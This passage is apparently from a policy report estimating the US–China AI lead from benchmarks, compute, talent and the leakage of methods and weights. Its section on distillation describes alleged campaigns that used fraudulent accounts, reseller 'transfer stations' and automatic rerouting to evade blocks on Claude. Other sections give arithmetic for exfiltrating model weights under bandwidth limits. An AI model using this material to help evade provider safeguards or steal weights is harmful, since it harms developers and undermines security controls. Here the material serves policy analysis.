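Public scores cover only models that outsiders can test. Developers often use a new model internally for weeks or months before they release it, and they may keep the strongest back for commercial or safety reasons. The lag between internal models is:

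*internal lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release*

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The company announced the model six weeks later, but only selected partners could use it. Fable 5, a public model with about the same score, followed on 9 June, 15 weeks after staff got access to Mythos Preview. If the public lag is six months and Chinese developers wait one month before releasing a model (an assumption), the internal lag is about six and a half months using the six-week delay, or eight and a half months using the 15-week delay.

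scaling01 suspects that this explains much of China's apparent progress in mid-2026, with American companies holding back their best models because the legal position was so uncertain. That is plausible after the government's interventions in June, but hard to test from outside.

Benchmarks measure what one copy of a model can do, not how many copies a state has the chips to run. If the leader and follower have equally good models but the leader can run ten times as many copies, their scores will be identical, but the leader will get roughly ten times as much work done. The number of copies also depends on the model's size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (adjustable weights), so each copy needs a lot of hardware.

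Scores also don't measure how widely a country uses its AI. China Daily reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model over the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. China also installs nearly nine times as many industrial robots as the United States, according to the Stanford figures that Rogelberg cites. A follower that uses slightly weaker models in more factories could gain more from AI than the leader does, at least for a while.

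Military use is harder to judge. Cyber tests are the closest public evidence, but AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders. An armed force may also be unable to use its country's best model, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

### Reporting a lead

An adviser can avoid most of these confusions by reporting the lead as a dated range, in six steps:

1. Choose a yardstick that fits the decision, such as long cyber tasks for a deal on cyber weapons, and name it.
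2. Name the models on each side and their release dates.
3. Give the backward gap as a range, using the leader's models just above and just below the follower's, and widen it for the uncertainty in the scores.
4. Check the range against a second evaluator and at least one private test.
5. Give any forward gap separately and label it a forecast.
6. Add an allowance for unreleased models on both sides, and describe computing capacity and actual use in words instead of converting them into months.

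The 2026 entry might read: "On hard tests of general and cyber ability, the best Chinese models released between April and September were four to eight months behind the best public American models. The gap may be up to three months longer if unreleased American models are counted. According to one forecast, a Chinese model will match the general ability of Mythos Preview between late December 2026 and June 2027."

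## Estimating the compute and talent parts of the lead

Test scores measure existing models, but how long a lead lasts depends more on what each side can put into its next ones. A state has to build or buy compute and hire skilled people, so these inputs change fairly slowly, and an adviser can forecast them better than most parts of the lead.

### The installed stock of compute

A comparison of national compute can measure the installed stock (all the AI chips a country has running), the chips added each year, the quality of a single chip, or the electricity available to run the chips. Published ratios range from about 3:1 to almost 50:1 in America's favour, largely because they measure different things.

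*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States held 75% of the world's stock of AI computing power in April 2025 and China 15%, a ratio of 5:1. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, arrived at the same split for 2024 and expected it to hold through 2027. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* instead estimates the number of chips from shipment data, with 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China. This ratio is only about 3:1, probably because the count doesn't adjust for differences in chip performance.

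National totals also exaggerate the advantage of any one American developer. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled two-thirds of its compute in a single national project, it would have 10% of the world total there, compared with 15–20% for the largest American company. The American lead in compute for training one very large model would then be 2:1 at most. China has had a programme to link its data centres like an electricity grid since 2022, but several competing companies still build its frontier models, so pooling has not yet happened and is a development to watch for.

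### Yearly additions, and the 4% and 2% figures

The best-known forecast of yearly additions to compute is in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published after President Trump's chip decision of December 2025. McGuire multiplied the number of chips Nvidia and Huawei might make by the performance on each company's public roadmap.

| McGuire's high case for Huawei | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
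|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia AI chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In 2026 Huawei would produce 30% as many chips as Nvidia but only 4% as much computing power, which implies that Nvidia's average chip is about seven times as powerful. These assumptions are generous to Huawei. McGuire's median case halves Huawei's production, which puts its computing power at less than 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic repeats the 4% and 2% figures without mentioning that they are the high case.

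The forecast leaves out other Chinese and American chipmakers. Chan reports that Huawei made about half of the Chinese-designed AI chips sold in China in 2025. Doubling the 4% to include the rest still leaves China below a tenth of Nvidia, and counting the chips that Google and Amazon make would lower China's share. Huawei's production is also uncertain. Goujon and colleagues estimate that China could make the processors for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Huawei chips in 2027, depending on how many processors are faulty and how much factory space Huawei gives to making them. But assuming 6 million chips instead of 4 million would only raise McGuire's 2% to 3%.

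The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gets a similar result with a different method. It estimates that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. The range is wide because Nvidia's newest chips run much faster with less precise arithmetic, and analysts disagree about which speed to count.

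### Where an 11-fold advantage could come from

Anthropic also writes that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened Chinese access to American chips. It credits this figure to "one study", without giving a year or saying whether it refers to stock or additions. An adviser should therefore not rest much on it, though simple arithmetic shows that the number is plausible for the stock:

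*new ratio = (leader's stock + leader's additions) ÷ (follower's stock + follower's additions)*

Suppose the American compute stock starts at 75 and doubles every year, while China's starts at 15. In one case, the United States adds 25 times as much compute as China each year, which matches McGuire's 4%. In the other, sales and smuggling reduce the ratio to eight.

| | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years |
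|---|---|---|---|
| American stock | 75 | 150 | 300 |
| Chinese stock, additions at 25:1 | 15 | 18 | 24 |
| Ratio | 5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Chinese stock, additions at 8:1 | 15 | 24 | 43 |
| Ratio | 5 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

With tight controls, the ratio passes 11 during the second year. With leaks, it barely reaches seven and can never exceed eight. So the American lead in installed compute probably grows in either case, but by how much depends mostly on how many American chips China obtains.

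### Chip quality and electricity

McGuire finds that the best American chip is about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and expects it to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. According to Huawei's roadmap, its 2026 chips will have less processing power than its existing Ascend 910C. The company plans nothing better than Nvidia's previous-generation H200 until the end of 2027.

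A developer can make up for weak chips by using more of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and be harder to coordinate. Goujon and colleagues estimated 2.5 times the energy use for the same computing power.

China can supply the extra electricity its chips need more easily than most countries could. Goujon and colleagues project that by 2030 it will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than double the American figure. Much of it would come from coal plants that now run less than half the time. Dividing by 2.5 to allow for Chinese chips leaves the equivalent of about 110 gigawatts, which they judge is still enough to match total American compute. American companies are waiting for grid connections, permits and equipment.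 Electricity is the one input in this comparison where China leads, but it cannot use most of that advantage until it has the chips. If it solved its chip problem, it could probably build data centres faster than the United States.

### Chips that Washington allows China to buy

The United States first restricted advanced AI chips as a class in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then sold China a deliberately weakened chip, the H20, until April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the H20 too, according to Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling. The Institute for Progress (2025) reports that the department had approved only limited quantities by October.

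In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. A January rule lets officials decide case by case whether to approve sales of chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. China may buy no more than half the number of chips sold in the United States, and the US government takes up to 25% of the revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*.

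By the end of May 2026, the department had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send to China. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) took the numbers from licence records released by a House committee. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. By McGuire's figures, 3 million H200s would equal about 9% of Nvidia's computing power for the year, so 879,000 chips of that class would equal about 2.6%, which is close to Huawei's whole output in the median case.

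The Institute for Progress (2026) thinks the effect could be larger. It calculates that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make in 2026. The two estimates must be based on very different levels of Chinese production, and nobody outside China can yet tell which is more accurate.

Approved chips may also not have been delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the committee's records are labelled "Approved, not shipped". In May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s and none had received any, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero (Tom's Hardware). Beijing had earlier blocked imports of the H20, which McGuire considers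 a bargaining tactic to obtain better chips. These licences could reduce the lead quickly, but an adviser should check deliveries before counting that loss.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI notes that analysts thought volumes were fairly low in late 2023, but reporters found widespread evidence of smuggling the following year. In one case, according to Anthropic, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. If each chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 (an assumption), that would be around 60,000 chips, or a little over 1% of the Chinese total that CSIS counts. Several networks of that size would matter but would not close a 5:1 gap.

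Having chips made abroad may have been a more important form of evasion. McGuire writes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced nearly 3 million processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Some Huawei chips that analysts credit to Chinese factories may therefore contain Taiwanese parts, in which case China's own production is weaker than it looks.

Chinese companies can also rent American chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres. This was legal because export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this loophole (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). From February 2027, exporters will need a licence to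 send advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries (Inquisitr, *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips*, 2026). A separate provision covers shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026).

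The rule works through licences for new shipments, so it may have less effect on chips already installed. Renting out compute is still a much smaller permanent loss than selling it, because a data centre can cut off a tenant.

### What holds back Chinese chipmaking

Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that produce it. Export controls keep those machines out of China. Chinese factories instead print each layer several times with older equipment, which raises costs and spoils more chips. TSMC has more than 11 times as much capacity for its most advanced chips as Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have for theirs, according to Goujon and colleagues. (This has nothing to do with Anthropic's 11-fold estimate.)

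Memory may be the tighter limit. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have about 85% of the market, and the American company Micron has the rest. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate that Huawei could have obtained 1.5 million processors in 2025 but finished only 200,000–300,000 chips because it lacked memory. Huawei's new Ascend 950PR uses Chinese-made memory, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*, but Goujon and colleagues regard large-scale production as unproven.

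Chinese factories also depend on foreign companies to maintain their machines. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop that work. China could retaliate by withholding the metals and magnets that toolmakers need, so tightening the controls further could hurt the leader.

### Do the controls defeat themselves?

Chan argues that export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. Forkast reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, and that Bernstein Research predicts Chinese capacity will exceed domestic demand by 2028.

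The revenue is good evidence that Huawei is growing. The market shares are weaker evidence because they measure who supplies China, not how much computing power China gets. If Washington blocked all of China's chip imports, Chinese suppliers' share would rise to 100% without China getting any more chips. Bernstein's forecast is also hard to reconcile with that of McGuire, who expects China's shortage to get worse as demand grows exponentially.

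How much Chan's effect matters depends on how far ahead the adviser is planning. The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America enforced its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well. Even if the effect is real, it could come too late to matter for a bargain in 2027.

A more immediate way around the controls is to use chips more efficiently. Chinese developers have become very good at this, for example by building models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a technique that reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient for less than 2% more compute. But offsetting a 5:1 disadvantage would take seven or eight gains of that size, and American developers would have to copy none of them. That is unlikely, since Chinese companies publish much of this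 work.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China's gap with the United States was mainly in compute. He was raising money, so he had reason to blame a shortage that money might fix, but Goujon and colleagues report similar statements from Alibaba and Z.ai.

### Where the researchers come from and where they work

Talent is much harder to count than chips. Most studies sample researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Chan estimates that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the total in 2022. MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, looked at roughly the top fifth of NeurIPS authors and distinguished between where they earned their first degree and where they worked.

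| Share of top-tier researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

Measured by where researchers work, the American lead over China fell from more than 5:1 to 1.5:1 in three years. Among about the top 2% of authors, it was still nearly 5:1, with 57% working in the United States and 12% in China. These figures are four years old. They also leave out people at companies that have stopped publishing their best work, which probably understates the American share.

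The change came mainly from new researchers, not from people leaving America. In December 2025 Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there, a loss of about 2% a year. But China no longer needs many of them to return. In April 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

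Recent immigration rules could affect researchers who have yet to move more than those already settled. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas (the main American work visa for skilled foreigners) when the applicant is outside the country. The rule was initially set to last a year. A leading AI company can easily pay that for a star researcher, but a university or start-up may not pay it for a promising graduate. The following month China introduced a K visa for young scientists and engineers, who can apply without an employer's sponsorship. The studies above are too early to show the effects of either change. Departing staff also take ideas with them, which can matter more than the loss of their labour.

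The AI Futures Project considers a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent and concludes that it "barely even registers" beside compute. It argues that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so even a thousand times as much top talent would make progress only 25 times as fast. That number does not quite support the conclusion. If the same relationship held for smaller changes, twice the talent would make progress about 1.4 times as fast, and four times the talent about 1.9 times as fast. These gains are smaller than the American advantage in compute, but they are not negligible.

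Compute and talent also affect each other. Liang argues that a laboratory with few chips runs fewer experiments, trains fewer good researchers, and then loses them to laboratories with more chips. An adviser who adds the talent lead to the compute lead may therefore count part of the advantage twice.

### Compute and talent estimates for December 2026

| Part | Size of the American lead | Direction | Rate of erosion | Confidence |
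|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | About 5:1 (April 2025) | Probably widening | Each million H200s delivered gives China about 3% of Nvidia's 2026 output | Medium |
| Yearly additions | At least 25:1, Nvidia over Huawei | Widening, to 50:1 or more in 2027 | Slow from Chinese production, possibly fast from licensed sales | High on direction, low on the exact ratio |
| Chip quality | About 5:1 for the best chips | Widening, to 17:1 by late 2027 | Slow while lithography and memory hold China back | Medium to high |
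| Electricity | None: China has over twice as much to spare by 2030 | In China's favour | Little effect until China has more chips | Medium |
| Researchers | 1.5:1 in the top tier, nearly 5:1 among the elite (2022) | Narrowing | About 2% a year through departures, faster through new Chinese graduates | Low |

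## Estimating how fast algorithms and model weights leak

Unlike chips and staff, methods and model weights are information, so a follower can copy them without the leader losing them or even noticing. The more of a lead that comes from better methods, the more of it can leak.

### How much of the lead is method

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given ability than it needed a year earlier. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the requirement falls about sixfold each year. They put models on a common scale of ability and assumed that

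*ability = k × ln(training compute) + b*

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the algorithms. They took k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among frontier models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives the factor of six.

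The likely range is wide, from no gain to fiftyfold, mostly because the three families give different values of k. LLaMA 3.1 alone implies a twentyfold gain, but Ho and colleagues are somewhat suspicious of that figure.

Ability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year in total, so algorithms account for a little over half of the rise. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% or 80%. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

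This seems to conflict with Anthropic's May paper, which argued for tighter chip controls partly by claiming that most gains had historically come from using more compute. The two statements could both be true if the share of gains that comes from compute has changed. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Even if most *progress* comes from methods, most of the *lead* may not. Ho and colleagues' numbers allow a rough estimate of the lag that a shortage of compute would cause if both sides had the same methods:

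*months of lag from compute = 12 × 0.168 × ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ 0.55*

| Leader's advantage in training compute | Lag from compute alone | Left for methods if the lag is 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 2.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 5:1 | 5.9 months | 0.1 months |
| 10:1 | 8.4 months | −2.4 months |

The United States has about five times as much installed compute as China, which would explain nearly all of a six-month lag. If so, the methods behind public Chinese models, including any help from distillation, are already about as good as American ones. But developers keep their training compute secret, and the ratio between the best models on each side could be quite different. The lag explained by a 5:1 ratio also ranges from four to seven months, depending on which LLaMA family is used in the calculation. The calculation therefore can't establish how much of the lead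 comes from better methods. Still, an adviser shouldn't assume that a six-month lead means six months of secrets left to leak, because many may have leaked already.

### What is easy to carry away

A new architecture (the layout of a neural network) or a better training rule may fit on a few pages. An engineer can memorise it and explain it to a new employer in an afternoon.

Other knowledge is much bulkier. Developers now improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program grades the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This takes large collections of practice tasks with reliable graders, which nobody can memorise, although a thief could copy the files. Software tuned to Nvidia's chips is also worth less to a company that has to use Huawei's.

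Reinforcement learning adds a lot to a model's ability. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. So part of the recent gain comes from material that is hard to memorize and take elsewhere. But customers also see this part most clearly in a model's answers, which makes it a natural target for distillation.

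Some methods are useful only with a lot of compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A follower that stole the technique but had only enough compute for the small run would gain little.

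Kaplan's figure suggests that this protection is weak against a large company. An H200 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, about 32,000 H200s could complete 10²⁶ operations in three months. Washington has approved 150,000 advanced chips for Tencent alone, though approval doesn't guarantee delivery. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that published methods could soon be usable on clusters too small for inspectors to notice. A commenter replied that the figure covers most Claude models, but not necessarily the strongest. The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model, but a follower that copies a finished method skips most of the failed experiments behind it.

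### Publication and rediscovery

Published methods reach a follower immediately. Google researchers described the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in a public 2017 paper, and competitors built on it freely.

American developers are now far more secretive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". An agreement that required the leader to open its research would undo much of this secrecy.

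Chinese companies have published more than American ones, so publishing may currently help the leader more than the follower. That could change, because Anthropic reports that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models to themselves.

A follower can also work out a secret method independently, and knowing that the method works helps a lot. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It explained the general idea but kept the details private. DeepSeek showed a similar model two months later, and in January 2025, about four months after o1-preview, it published the weights of its R1 model with an account of the training. This delay would be the best available measure of independent rediscovery, except that American agencies allege DeepSeek had help from distillation.

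### Staff who change employers

Nobody has published a good measure of how much knowledge departing researchers take with them. Moving to a competitor is legal, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that prevent it. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research, and Tencent later made Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. Trade-secret law still forbids researchers who leave from passing on confidential methods, but they remember which approaches failed.

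A few departures can be enough to leak a method. About 2% of the leading Chinese researchers at American institutions left each year between 2019 and 2025. If 200 people know a method and 2% of them go to the follower each year, the first will leave after about three months on average. Real secrets probably last longer, because the people who know them are unusually well paid and many don't want to move to China. But staff also move between American companies, so the number who know a secret grows over time.

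### Distillation

A company that wants to distil a rival's model first writes a large set of questions, usually in a field where its own model is weak. It sends them to the stronger model, collects the answers and any visible reasoning, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model on the rest. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that use false accounts to distil a competitor's model.

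In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The think tank SCSP breaks down these and later allegations by company in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, as alleged by Anthropic |
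|---|---|
| Alibaba (22 April to 5 June 2026) | Over 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

In September Anthropic raised its count for Alibaba to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That period overlaps with the earlier one, so the two numbers can't be added. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

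The same month, three US federal security agencies made their own accusations in a joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's original three, and said Beijing probably knew. Many requests went through "transfer stations", resellers that hide a customer's location. Developers also shared premium subscriptions to save money and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

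Distillation can be very fast. SCSP reports that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic sold Fable 5 for three days in June, switched it off, and brought it back around the start of July. Moonshot announced K3 that month. If the allegation is correct, data from Fable 5 went into K3 within weeks. It can only have shaped the last stages of training, though, because pre-training a model of K3's size takes much longer.

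It is harder to establish how much time distillation saves. The agencies describe it as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it shortens development "significantly", but give no number. Their account also says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, even though neither model was out by then. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain some of this discrepancy, but it is still a reason to treat the passage with care.

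The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gains from distillation. MiniMax had nearly 90 times as many recorded exchanges as DeepSeek, yet American government tests have repeatedly put DeepSeek among the strongest Chinese developers, though DeepSeek may have relied more on other companies' models. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, or pieces of words, even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total only about 300 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3. Distilled answers can be far more useful per word than ordinary web pages, but they supplement pre-training rather than replace it. Anthropic accepts that a company needs a minimum amount of compute to distil effectively.

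The timing also counts against distillation as the main reason China caught up. The American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025, according to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index. The agencies date the known campaigns from late 2024, so most of the catching up came before them, and the lead grew during their first year. But it might have grown more without distillation, and earlier campaigns may have gone unnoticed. SCSP warns that convergence doesn't prove the cause and credits Chinese companies with real engineering gains.

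DeepSeek answered part of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. It said it had not trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that web pages in its base model's training data contained many answers those models had written. Anthropic quotes two franker Chinese sources: an article in a state-owned outlet that called distillation the industry's "back door", and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. Anthropic chose those quotations to support its case for new laws, but they're hard to dismiss entirely.

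Distillation probably helps Chinese developers most with coding, reasoning and tool use, and keeps them closer to the frontier in those areas than they would otherwise be. It could plausibly save them a few months, but nobody has shown that it saves more.

Chinese developers also use American models as ordinary research tools. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for software development. Such use speeds up the follower's work without copying anything, and the benefit ends once the provider manages to cut off access.

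### Theft of methods and weights

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While working with Chinese start-ups, Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them. He began copying them in May 2022, and Google didn't catch it until late 2023. So one employee with access to the files can leak even hardware-specific knowledge that nobody could memorise.

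Outsiders can steal methods too. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from staff discussions. The hacker didn't reach the systems that held the models.

There is no well-documented public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. But a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. Weights have leaked in other ways. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was on public file-sharing networks.

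Model weights are small files for something so valuable. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about six hours. If the owner limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, it would take more than eight months. Anthropic introduced limits of this general kind in May 2025, when its security standard still did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

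The most detailed public assessment is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security. The highest level would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. They concluded that no developer could reach it at the time, and that doing so would take years and government help. Companies have improved their security since, but an adviser should assume that a determined state could steal at least some frontier weights.

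### Why the channel matters

The same amount of leakage can have very different effects over time. Suppose the follower is six months behind the leader and, without leaks, makes as much progress in a year as the leader makes in nine months.

| Lag in months | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Follower steals the current weights once | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Follower steals methods and makes 11 months' progress a year | 6 | 7 | 8 |
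| Distillation holds the lag steady, then stops after a year | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Stealing weights closes the current gap immediately, but the follower doesn't learn how to build the next model, so the gap reopens at the old rate. The follower also needs enough chips to run the stolen model. Stolen methods don't narrow the gap at first, but they speed up the follower's progress afterwards. In this example, they become more valuable than the stolen weights after three years, if they stay useful that long. Distillation works only while the follower has access to new models, so the leader can still limit it after the first leak by restricting that access.

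### Low, middle and high leakage

The delays below are judgements based on the evidence above, and an adviser can use them to estimate catch-up time.

| Case | Important methods reach the follower after | Distillation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | More than 12 months | Mostly blocked | No theft |
| Middle | 4 to 8 months | Continues with interruptions | No theft of the best models |
| High | Less than 3 months | Continues freely | At least one theft a year |

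The middle case fits 2026 best. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1-preview's approach, and Chinese models are four to eight months behind on hard tests. Anthropic hopes for something close to the low case. It suggests that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That estimate combines the two measures, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would come from stopping distillation.

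The clearest test of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation would be a long and effective block on foreign access to American models. If Chinese progress in coding and reasoning slowed within a few months, distillation had been important. If it continued at the same pace, Chinese labs were relying on their own research, stolen methods or more compute. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June can't serve as this test because it lasted only about three weeks and other American models stayed available.

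Stolen methods should show up in pre-training, where distillation probably helps less. If Chinese developers suddenly got much more ability from the same compute after an unpublished American advance, that would be suspicious, especially if their new models shared its unusual design details. Stolen weights would be harder to detect, because China might use them only inside its government or research laboratories. The best signs would be an intrusion at an American developer, or a Chinese model that closely matched an American one in its strengths and odd mistakes. A model identifying itself as Claude is very weak evidence, because the web now contains a lot of text that Claude wrote.

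## Working out whether the lead is widening or shrinking

A follower improves through its own research and by learning from the leader. The lead grows when the leader improves faster than the follower does from both sources combined. Gan's model of the two countries expresses this as one equation, which an adviser can use to forecast the lead from estimates of compute and leakage.

### The follower's two sources of progress

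In the simplest version of the model, the follower's ability rises each month by

*a + d × G*

where G is the capability gap, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. (Gan writes δ for d.) Diffusion is fastest when the gap is wide, because there is more to copy, and it stops when the follower draws level.

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks by a + dG each month. This means that the quantity G + a/d shrinks at a constant rate d, so after t months

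*G(t) + a/d = (G + a/d) × e^(−dt)*

where the G on the right is the gap when the leader stopped. The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time:

*T = ln(1 + dG/a) ÷ d*

One unit of ability is what the leader currently gains in a month. A follower that is six months behind and keeping pace is then six units behind and also gains one unit a month, so a + 6d = 1. Gan assumes that this follower would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. Together, these conditions give a value of about 0.20 for a and about 0.13 for d, so diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress.

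| Months after the leader stops | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining gap | 6.0 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Follower's gain per month | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of that gain from diffusion | 80% | 70% | 55% | 33% | 0% |

Catching up takes twice as long as expected from the lag because the follower slows down as it has less left to copy. It closes 2.5 units of the gap in the first three months but only 0.7 in the last three.

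In Gan's full model, the follower's own research also speeds up as it gets more chips and as better AI helps its researchers. Diffusion then closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress.

### Why a follower with its own compute catches up sooner

Now suppose the follower is still six months behind and keeping pace, but learns nothing from the leader. Its own research must then supply the whole unit a month. The follower doesn't slow down as the gap closes, so it catches up in six months instead of 12.

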